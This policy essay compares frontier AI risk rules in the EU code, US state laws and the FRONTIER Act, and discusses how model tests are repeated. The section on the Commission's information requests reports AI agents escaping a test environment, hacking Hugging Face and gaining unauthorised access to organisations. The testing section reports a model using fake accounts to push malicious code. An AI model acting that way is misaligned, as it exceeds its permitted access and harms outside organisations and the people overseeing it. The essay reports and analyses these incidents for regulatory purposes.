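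The 1972 ruling on crash-test dummies was based on reproducibility alone, while the code also requires external validity. But a developer can show that a test is reproducible by giving its data and methods to the AI Office in confidence, so officials may be the only outsiders able to repeat it. Such secrecy makes sense for a test about making viruses but much less for one about manipulation.

Developers must also hire independent evaluators unless they search early and still cannot find anyone qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use the second exception, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, find that the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. It may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially increase the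 risk. The developer can then also skip the public summary and the six-monthly updates to its report.

The allowance saves effort when a company releases a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. Its weakness is that the reference model may count as safe only because nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. A model that was on the market before the code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's assessment, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risk unacceptable.

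### Why developers use capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Developers prefer these thresholds to probabilities because they can test a model's abilities before release, whereas the probability of a disaster also depends on people they know little about.

Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000:

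Yearly chance of an attack without the model ≈ 100 × 1/100,000 = 0.1%

Yearly chance of an attack with the model ≈ 100 × 1/10,000 = 1%

If only 10 people try, the chance with the model is 0.1%, and if 1,000 try, it is nearly 10%. A laboratory can measure how much the model helps a volunteer with a harmless substitute task, which gives some evidence about each person's chance of success, but it cannot measure how many people want to make a weapon. Aviation engineers can estimate failure rates from tests of parts and decades of service, but AI developers have no comparable record for this kind of attack.

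A threshold lets the developer act without knowing the number of attackers, but it also does not reflect that number. The risk could rise tenfold because more people try, without moving the model to a higher tier or triggering stronger safeguards. In principle, the code addresses this by requiring developers to monitor models after release and update their reports if the assessment proves materially inaccurate.

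### How small increases in risk add up

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. Some of the code's categories depend on a baseline. For example, its definition of cyber risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, which means lowering them from their current level.

There is a good argument for judging models this way. If anyone can download a model that gives dangerous advice, holding back another that gives the same advice may prevent no attacks and deprive people of the second model's benefits. The code applies this reasoning to security. It exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

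The trouble starts when the baseline moves. Suppose a developer accepts each model if its risk is about the same as the last one's, and treats an increase of 5% as "about the same". After ten releases:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

The risk has risen by about 63%, although no single release looked alarming. After 15 releases it has more than doubled.

Benchmarks can easily miss such small steps. If a model solves half of 500 test questions and its successor solves 52.5%, the difference is 2.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for the difference, treating the two results as independent, is:

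1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points

The developer could honestly report no significant change. If scores kept rising by 5% each time, the tenth successor would solve about 81% of the questions. Comparing it with the original model would immediately show the change. The simplest remedy is to compare every new model with the same reference.

The code offers partial protection. A model released since the code was published can serve as a reference only if the developer has completed the full assessment and found the risk acceptable. Fixed capability tiers would also catch a gradual rise in capability. But the code does not clearly stop developers from using a model that relied on the "similarly safe" allowance as the next reference, and they can also rewrite their capability tiers.

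Comparing a model's risk with that of rival models can also hide the risk they create together. Suppose the yearly chance of a terrible attack is 1 in 10,000 without advanced models and 1 in 1,000 once any one of ten equally capable models is available. Each developer can correctly say that its own model's marginal risk is zero, because withdrawing it would leave the other nine available. Yet together the ten models have made an attack ten times as likely.

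Marginal risk can help a developer decide whether holding back a model will do any good, but judging whether the public faces an acceptable risk also requires assessing the total risk. No single developer is well placed to do that.

### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, later revised), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined the written promises of 12 companies that published frameworks after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

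In the revised study, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed many of the gaps without inventing new practices.

Some of the lowest scores concerned risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Several frameworks describe a harm to avoid:

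| Developer | Overall score | Harm described in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Meta | 21% | Specific outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | "Severe harm", which it does not define |
| xAI | 16% | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from misuse only |

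No framework gave both the severity of a harm and the probability of that harm that the company would accept. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's figure, for example, whether the company would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of killing thousands of people. No company described a process for setting its tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and information from industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public.

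Stelling and colleagues also found clauses on marginal risk. In its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small". OpenAI had a similar clause. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and safeguards failed, so a danger that another company's model also posed might not count.

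Developers could also remove thresholds. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, published in August 2025.

The ranking deserves some caution. SaferAI took its criteria from the earlier framework by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study. It had also helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. In another assessment, AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI judged only written promises, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. It also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The findings on risk tolerance are more reliable, because checking whether a framework gives a probability takes less judgement.

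### Should the public set a number?

Campos and colleagues want tolerances stated as a probability and a severity, and Khlaaf and West want democratic bodies to decide what is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues give two practical reasons for stating a tolerance. Without one, outsiders can only infer how much risk a company accepts from its choice of safeguards, which they struggle to judge. A written figure also makes it obvious when the company relaxes its standards.

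The usual reply, which is largely true, is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI because the technology is changing so quickly. A precise figure such as 0.03% could give false confidence, and a company under pressure to release a model could choose the expert with the lowest estimate.

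But developers can also use uncertainty as an excuse to leave a risk out. Cohere's framework excludes the risk of AI systems copying themselves, partly because studies of its likelihood are immature. The code instead invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

As in Levy and Perl's proposal for failure rates, a public authority could also set the limit before anyone knows how to measure a particular model's risk. Suppose it limits the annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people to 1 in 10,000, and independent experts' estimates for a new model range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million. It would still be unclear whether the model passes, but the developer would have to rule out the part of the range above the limit or add safeguards. Without the limit, the developer could call the same range "low" and go ahead.

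So there is a stronger case for setting a public limit than for trusting any one estimate. Capability thresholds would still be useful in practice, but developers would have to explain why a model below a given threshold, with the planned safeguards, stays within the limit. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that adequately explained this.

Evidence about what people will accept is easier to interpret for self-driving cars than for general-purpose models, because most people have seen careful driving and can use it as a comparison. Few have any sense of what a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an engineered epidemic would mean. Participants in the British government's workshops on self-driving cars liked the proposed standard more once they understood it, so a quick poll with no discussion could be a poor guide.

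The code does little to fill this gap. It lists surveys, lay interviews and community consultations as possible ways to study a model's effects on people, but it does not require developers to use them or to ask how much risk people would accept. A framework must describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to release a model, but a developer can comply by stating that they do not.

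### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Refusing to sign does not remove a developer's legal duties. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

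The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine a company for misleading or incomplete answers.

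The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests.

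Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. These topics concern how well the companies manage risk, so a company could answer every question satisfactorily and still have set its tolerance for risk too high.

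Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. If the exclusion applies to a model that escapes during testing, the developer's duties could begin only after some of the most dangerous moments.

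The AI Office may also lack the staff to challenge a developer's reasoning. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit.

In early December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

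## US frontier AI laws and bills: a harm threshold and a benefit test

Under the EU code, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Three US states have passed laws that also leave this decision to the developer, although they state in figures how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add a rule for acceptable risk, requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

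### Three state laws with one definition of catastrophe

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. All three use the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

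In all three, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

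New York's legislature originally set the figure at 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the March 2026 amendments aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes.

Large developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The laws differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and audits. The table draws on comparisons by two think tanks, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and on the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort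 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

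None of these laws sets a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management and has public bodies check their claims. The argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a compliance audit, like the one in Illinois, mostly shows whether a company keeps its promises, so a company that promised little could pass.

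### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a long discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July they introduced its core as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

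The bill would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and sort developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers would also have all the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model, and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
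| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a risk framework, register, and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute's blog, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. The June draft would have required every developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an IVO.

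The auditor checks each year whether a developer has followed its framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The IVO needs a standard for that judgment, and the benefit test provides one.

### The harm that counts and the risk that is allowed

The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as the states, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. These figures determine which risks the bill covers, not how much harm it tolerates. How large a covered risk may be depends on the benefit test.

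Under the bill, a model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people would pose no catastrophic risk, although few people would call it safe. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 60 people could be a catastrophic risk, but the bill might still permit it if the benefits were large enough.

If Congress lowered the harm threshold from 50 people to 10, the bill would cover more kinds of accident, but a developer could still justify any of them by pointing to a large enough benefit.

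The bill's threshold concerns the size of the harm that could happen, so the Secretary of Commerce could act on a foreseeable risk before anyone had been hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* blurs the distinction between possible and actual harm when it says that under the bill the government can "only act on large events".

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people can already find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". The second exclusion is well drafted because it sets the baseline at what is available without foundation models, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by showing that rivals' models provide the same information.

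### What the benefit test leaves open

The bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this the benchmark for the IVO's assessment. The bill applies the benefit-risk test used for medical devices to a whole population instead of a patient.

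The definition omits most of what an assessor would need for the calculation, including whether the developer's profits count as a benefit, how to compare money with lives, and what period to cover. It also leaves unclear whether to count everything people gain from a model or only what they would lose if they had to use a competitor's. For a popular chatbot with several close competitors, that loss could be a small fraction of the total gain.

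The FRONTIER Act also differs from the medical device standard, ISO 14971, which considers benefits only after the manufacturer has run out of practicable safeguards. Under the Act, a developer passes once the benefits outweigh the risk, even if a cheap safeguard would make the model much safer.

### The test with numbers

Suppose a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people:

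100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

To compare deaths with money, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they base on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the US Department of Transportation's figure in 2024 prices. On this measure the model's risk costs:

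10 × $13.7 million = $137 million a year

A developer that just qualifies for the top tier has $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $1.67 billion a year. If all of that revenue comes from this model and we use it as a proxy for benefit, the benefit is 12 times the cost, and the model easily passes the benefit test.

Revenue is a crude measure of benefit. It can understate what the public gains, because many people would pay more for a model than its price and many use one for free. It can also overstate the gain, because much of the money pays for chips and electricity that other industries could have used, and customers might have been nearly as happy with a rival model. The estimate of harm is rough too. The value of a statistical life comes from small risks to individuals, and multiplying it by 100,000 leaves out injuries, property damage and the political shock of a disaster.

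Even so, the sum shows how the rule works. The company above would reach the limit at about 122 expected deaths a year:

$1.67 billion ÷ $13.7 million ≈ 122

For a disaster that kills 100,000 people, this is a yearly chance of about 1 in 820. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would reach the limit at about 3,650 expected deaths a year, or a yearly chance of 1 in 27. Over ten years, that is a 31% chance of the disaster. A pure benefit test therefore allows a more successful company to impose more risk on everybody else.

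A numerical ceiling ignores revenue. The next table applies the limits from Britain's HSE to the same disaster at two different probabilities. For individual risk, it spreads the expected deaths evenly over about 340 million Americans. The last row scales HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more, using a rule common among safety engineers: an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. For 100,000 deaths, this gives:

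1/5,000 × 50/100,000 = 1 in 10 million a year

| Rule | Disaster chance 1 in 10,000 a year | Disaster chance 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of $1.67 billion must exceed the cost | Passes (cost $137 million) | Passes (cost $1.37 billion) |
| Individual risk below 1 in 1 million | Passes (1 in 34 million) | Passes (1 in 3.4 million) |
| Accident killing 50 or more: below 1 in 5,000 | Passes, at half the limit | Fails, at 5 times the limit |
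| Same limit scaled to 100,000 deaths: below 1 in 10 million | Fails, at 1,000 times the limit | Fails, at 10,000 times the limit |

So a ceiling is not always stricter than a benefit test. HSE's limit as written would allow the first model, because it treats 50 deaths and 100,000 alike. But at a 1 in 1,000 chance, the benefit test passes a model that the ceiling would reject, since the risk is five times the British limit for a single industrial site. The individual risk limit does not help with either model.

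The missing duty to reduce risk also matters. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the first model's chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000, preventing nine expected deaths a year, worth about $123 million. A British factory owner would have to buy it because the cost is far below the benefit, but the FRONTIER Act's definition would not require it because the model had already passed.

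### The case for balancing and the case against

The best argument for a benefit test is that delaying a useful model can also cause deaths. Suppose a model would save 2,000 lives a year by helping doctors catch diseases early, but its catastrophic risk amounts to 10 expected deaths a year. If removing that risk took six months, the delay would prevent 5 deaths but lead to 1,000 that the model would have prevented. A strict ceiling on risk would still require the delay. Regulators who look only at the harm from a product overlook the deaths caused by delaying it.

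This argument is weaker if an existing model could already catch most of those diseases, because the delay would then cause far fewer deaths. It also depends on the benefits being real, but the bill counts "anticipated" benefits. Developers have a strong incentive to predict large benefits, and outsiders would find it difficult to prove them wrong before release.

The main argument against balancing is that the benefits and harms can fall on different people. With a frontier model, unlike a heart valve, much of the gain goes to the developer, its investors and its customers, while an engineered epidemic would also kill people who had never used the model, including many in countries with no say in US law. Economists' common defence of cost-benefit rules, that most people gain overall across many decisions, is reasonable for road signs but poor for a disaster that may happen only once, because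 the people it kills cannot benefit from later decisions.

HSE's objection that pure balancing sets no upper limit on risk also applies here, as the 1 in 27 figure illustrates. Congress could add a maximum probability to the bill's definition, which would combine balancing with a ceiling, as Britain does. Lives lost to delay would still count in most decisions, but they could not justify a risk above that maximum.

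### Private verifiers and repeatable verdicts

Only IVOs would formally apply the benefit test, and only to the very large developers. The process in the U.S. House of Representatives bill has four main steps:

1. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry.
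2. A very large developer hires an IVO and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends the developer and the government a report on any weaknesses and how to fix them.
4. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about them, and the IVO then has 7 days to say whether this is enough.

The IVO cannot stop a release. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but it sets no fine for failing the benefit test. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to say when corrective action is mandatory. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves AI companies to do the cost-benefit analysis on their own models. The bill does leave the release decision to the companies,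 but for the largest ones an IVO would also do an analysis.

Would two IVOs reach the same verdict? The bill gives the Under Secretary power to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" findings, which is a more definite commitment to replication than anything in S. 3312. But each IVO proposes its own methods. Take the disaster that kills 100,000 people, and suppose two careful IVOs agree that the model's benefits are worth $500 million a year. One puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 1 million:

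First IVO: 100 expected deaths × $13.7 million = $1.37 billion, so the model fails

Second IVO: 0.1 expected deaths × $13.7 million = $1.37 million, so the model passes

Expert estimates of AI risks can easily differ this much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* notes that each developer would hire an IVO of its choice. Developers would therefore have reason to prefer the second. The Under Secretary could limit this by making all IVOs use the same method to value benefits and estimate risks. The bill allows minimum requirements for assessments but does not require them to cover how IVOs value benefits or estimate risks.

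The public would have little chance of checking the result. Developers must publish the reports but may black out trade secrets and details of their safeguards, and the government's copies are exempt from freedom of information requests.

To deter careless assessments, the bill has the Under Secretary revoke the licence of any IVO whose approved models turn out to fall short. This threat is weak for rare disasters, because a careless assessment may go unpunished for decades. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victims can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection has a practical reason, since no small firm could insure itself against 100,000 deaths, but it removes another penalty for poor work.

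### Emergency orders ignore the benefits

The bill would separately allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending. This power covers development and internal use as well as public release, and applies to all three tiers.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, without advance notice if the danger was too imminent to allow it. This order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

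The benefit test does not apply to these orders, so a model could pass the IVO's assessment and still be suspended. That seems sensible in an emergency, when there is no time to add up a year's benefits, but it leaves the limit of the power unclear. The bill requires the risk to be foreseeable and "material" but does not say how probable a material risk must be. One Secretary might treat a 1 in 10,000 chance as material, while another might require 1 in 100.

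An IVO must alert the Secretary within 72 hours only if a model both fails the benefit test and poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill does not require a referral when the risk is imminent but the IVO thinks the benefits outweigh it. Models below the top tier have no IVO to make a referral. Incident reports would go to the Under Secretary, but as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, nothing requires anyone to pass them on or act on them.

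### Harms that come one at a time

The June draft did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. The FRONTIER Act does, like the state laws.

Suppose an AI agent, acting without human oversight, cheats 400,000 people out of $5,000 each:

400,000 × $5,000 = $2 billion

The bill covers theft by false pretence, and the total loss is twice the threshold. But if each theft is a separate incident, the largest loss is $5,000 and there is no catastrophic risk under the bill. A prosecutor could argue that one model running one campaign is one incident, and a court might agree because the bill does not define "incident". The single-incident limit also excludes deaths that occur one at a time, such as suicides after conversations with a chatbot, however many there are.

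Restricting the test to catastrophic risks makes sense if other laws deal with more frequent harms, which regulators can spot in the statistics. The U.S. House of Representatives bill partly allows for this by leaving states free to pass consumer protection laws and laws to protect children from AI. Still, a developer could pass the benefit test while causing a great deal of harm, because the test weighs all the benefits against only the catastrophic risks.

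### A threshold that can only rise

The bill covers a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary must review this threshold at least every two years and set it at the level that best captures the models that pose catastrophic risk, but may only raise it. If a lower threshold would capture those models better, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

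This matters because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. Matching the abilities of a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would then take 0.75 × 10²⁶ in two years, and the new model would fall outside the law.

Some frontier models may already fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If the bill's counting method gives the same result, those models would need no public report, and the Secretary could not open an emergency case against them. Anthropic would remain a frontier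 developer if it had trained any model above the threshold, but its duties would cover only such models.

With a computing threshold, a developer knows before training starts whether the rules will apply, and small companies and universities can be confident that they won't. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed figure would also cover harmless models, which is presumably why the sponsors allowed increases. None of this explains why the figure should only be raised, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* proposes a power to lower it. The European Commission's power to designate individual models seems a better safeguard against this problem.

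### State laws under the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. The sponsors say in their summary that the ban targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It covers fewer state laws than the ban in the June draft, but it has no end date, while the June ban would have expired after three years.

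The ban on state rules has no delayed start, but developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on the work. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and granted a licence the same day, the requirement would start about 18 months after the bill became law. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market for IVOs to take years to develop. In the meantime, the largest developers would be subject to neither the state rules nor a working federal benefit test, though some of the bill's other duties would start sooner.

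### Other proposals and where they stand

OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. The bill will lapse, as S. 3312 did, unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

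The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a rival bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner, faces the same deadline. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST, with members chosen by security, commerce and finance officials and experts from inside and outside the industry. The board would identify abilities that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to models with these abilities at least 21 days before release.

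Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, so it would still cover dangerous models as training methods improve. But developers may not know whether the law covers them until the board has decided how to test for those abilities. The bill also doesn't set a pass mark. The agency would give security guidance, but developers could ignore it and release the model anyway.

California's SB 813 would also rely on private verifiers. It describes the level of risk they should aim for as "appropriate". That gives them even less guidance than the FRONTIER Act's test, which an assessor could at least try to apply by adding up benefits and harms.

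Anthropic has previously pressed for lighter rules. Its Frontier Model Transparency Framework would have required the largest developers to disclose their safety practices, but CSIS found that it was the only one of nine laws, bills and frameworks without measures to protect models from theft. Anthropic issued another framework in June 2026, and reports of a further draft followed in October. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, has also proposed a framework.

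On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for stricter rules. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they call for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also want mandatory independent audits, and they want states to be free to go further than federal law. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute.

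The letter specifies who should decide but not what they should decide. A government agency could adopt the same benefit test, also without specifying whose benefits count, and its standard would be just as binding. The agency could also set a maximum probability for a given number of deaths. The three state laws, the FRONTIER Act and Warner's bill set no such limit.

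## Government and outside tests of frontier models: can others repeat them?

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private verifiers would assess the largest developers' models. Government institutes and non-profits already test frontier models, mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies. Their tests could provide the "transparent, replicable, and objective assessments" mentioned in S. 3312, but only if outsiders can repeat them. Outsiders often can't, because the testers keep the questions secret or the developer has not released the model.

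### What the American and British institutes test

The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that every major US frontier developer now takes part voluntarily. According to CIO Dive, CAISI can evaluate models before and after their release. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its earlier guidance carries the old name.

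CAISI publishes some of its findings. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, from April 2026. Anyone can download that model, so another laboratory can test exactly the same one. Only the developer and its chosen testers have access to an unreleased American model, and the developer may change it before releasing it to the public.

The White House has been less open. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities on 3 August. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns mount* that the framework was still unpublished.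 Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether two models faced the same test or whether the test has a pass mark.

CAISI also works with Scale AI, a company that builds tests. Their DualChem test has 600 chemistry questions that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, such as how to synthesise a compound. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered roughly 67% correctly. FedScoop reports that models usually answered questions even when they classed them as potentially dangerous.

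Britain's AI Security Institute also tests hacking ability. It publishes methods and incident reports, and in October it issued guidance on gaps in testing, which Daws covers in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026). In one of the Institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer outside the laboratory to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

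### Three ways to repeat a test

People who call a test "replicable" can mean quite different things. It helps to keep three words apart:

- A test is *repeatable* if the same team gets the same result again.
- It is *reproducible* if another team gets that result with the same questions, code and settings.
- It is *replicable* if another team reaches the same finding with materials of its own.

A test can be perfectly reproducible without being very replicable. Suppose a chemistry test has 200 questions, and a model always gets the same 160 right and the same 40 wrong. Every laboratory that uses those questions will report 80%. Now a second laboratory writes 200 new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two scores is:

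1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8 percentage points

One laboratory could report 77% and the other 84% without either making a mistake.

NIST's statistical guidance, AI 800-3, draws the same distinction between accuracy on a test's own questions and accuracy on similar ones. It recommends a statistical model that estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty. NIST tried this on 22 frontier models and three well-known benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that do not use regression. In the chemistry example, an evaluator who looked only at repeated runs would report no uncertainty.

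Replicability matters most for public risk because people will ask models different questions from those on the test. Reproducibility is still useful as the easiest way to catch a programming error or an invented result.

### What an evaluator has to disclose

A team that only wants to repeat its own test must record everything in the middle column of this table but need not publish any of it.

| Item | For another team to reproduce the test | For another team to replicate the finding |
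|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and settings | The same |
| Prompts | Every prompt, word for word | The ability they measure, their difficulty and some examples |
| Tools | Software and internet access, as configured | The kinds of tool allowed |
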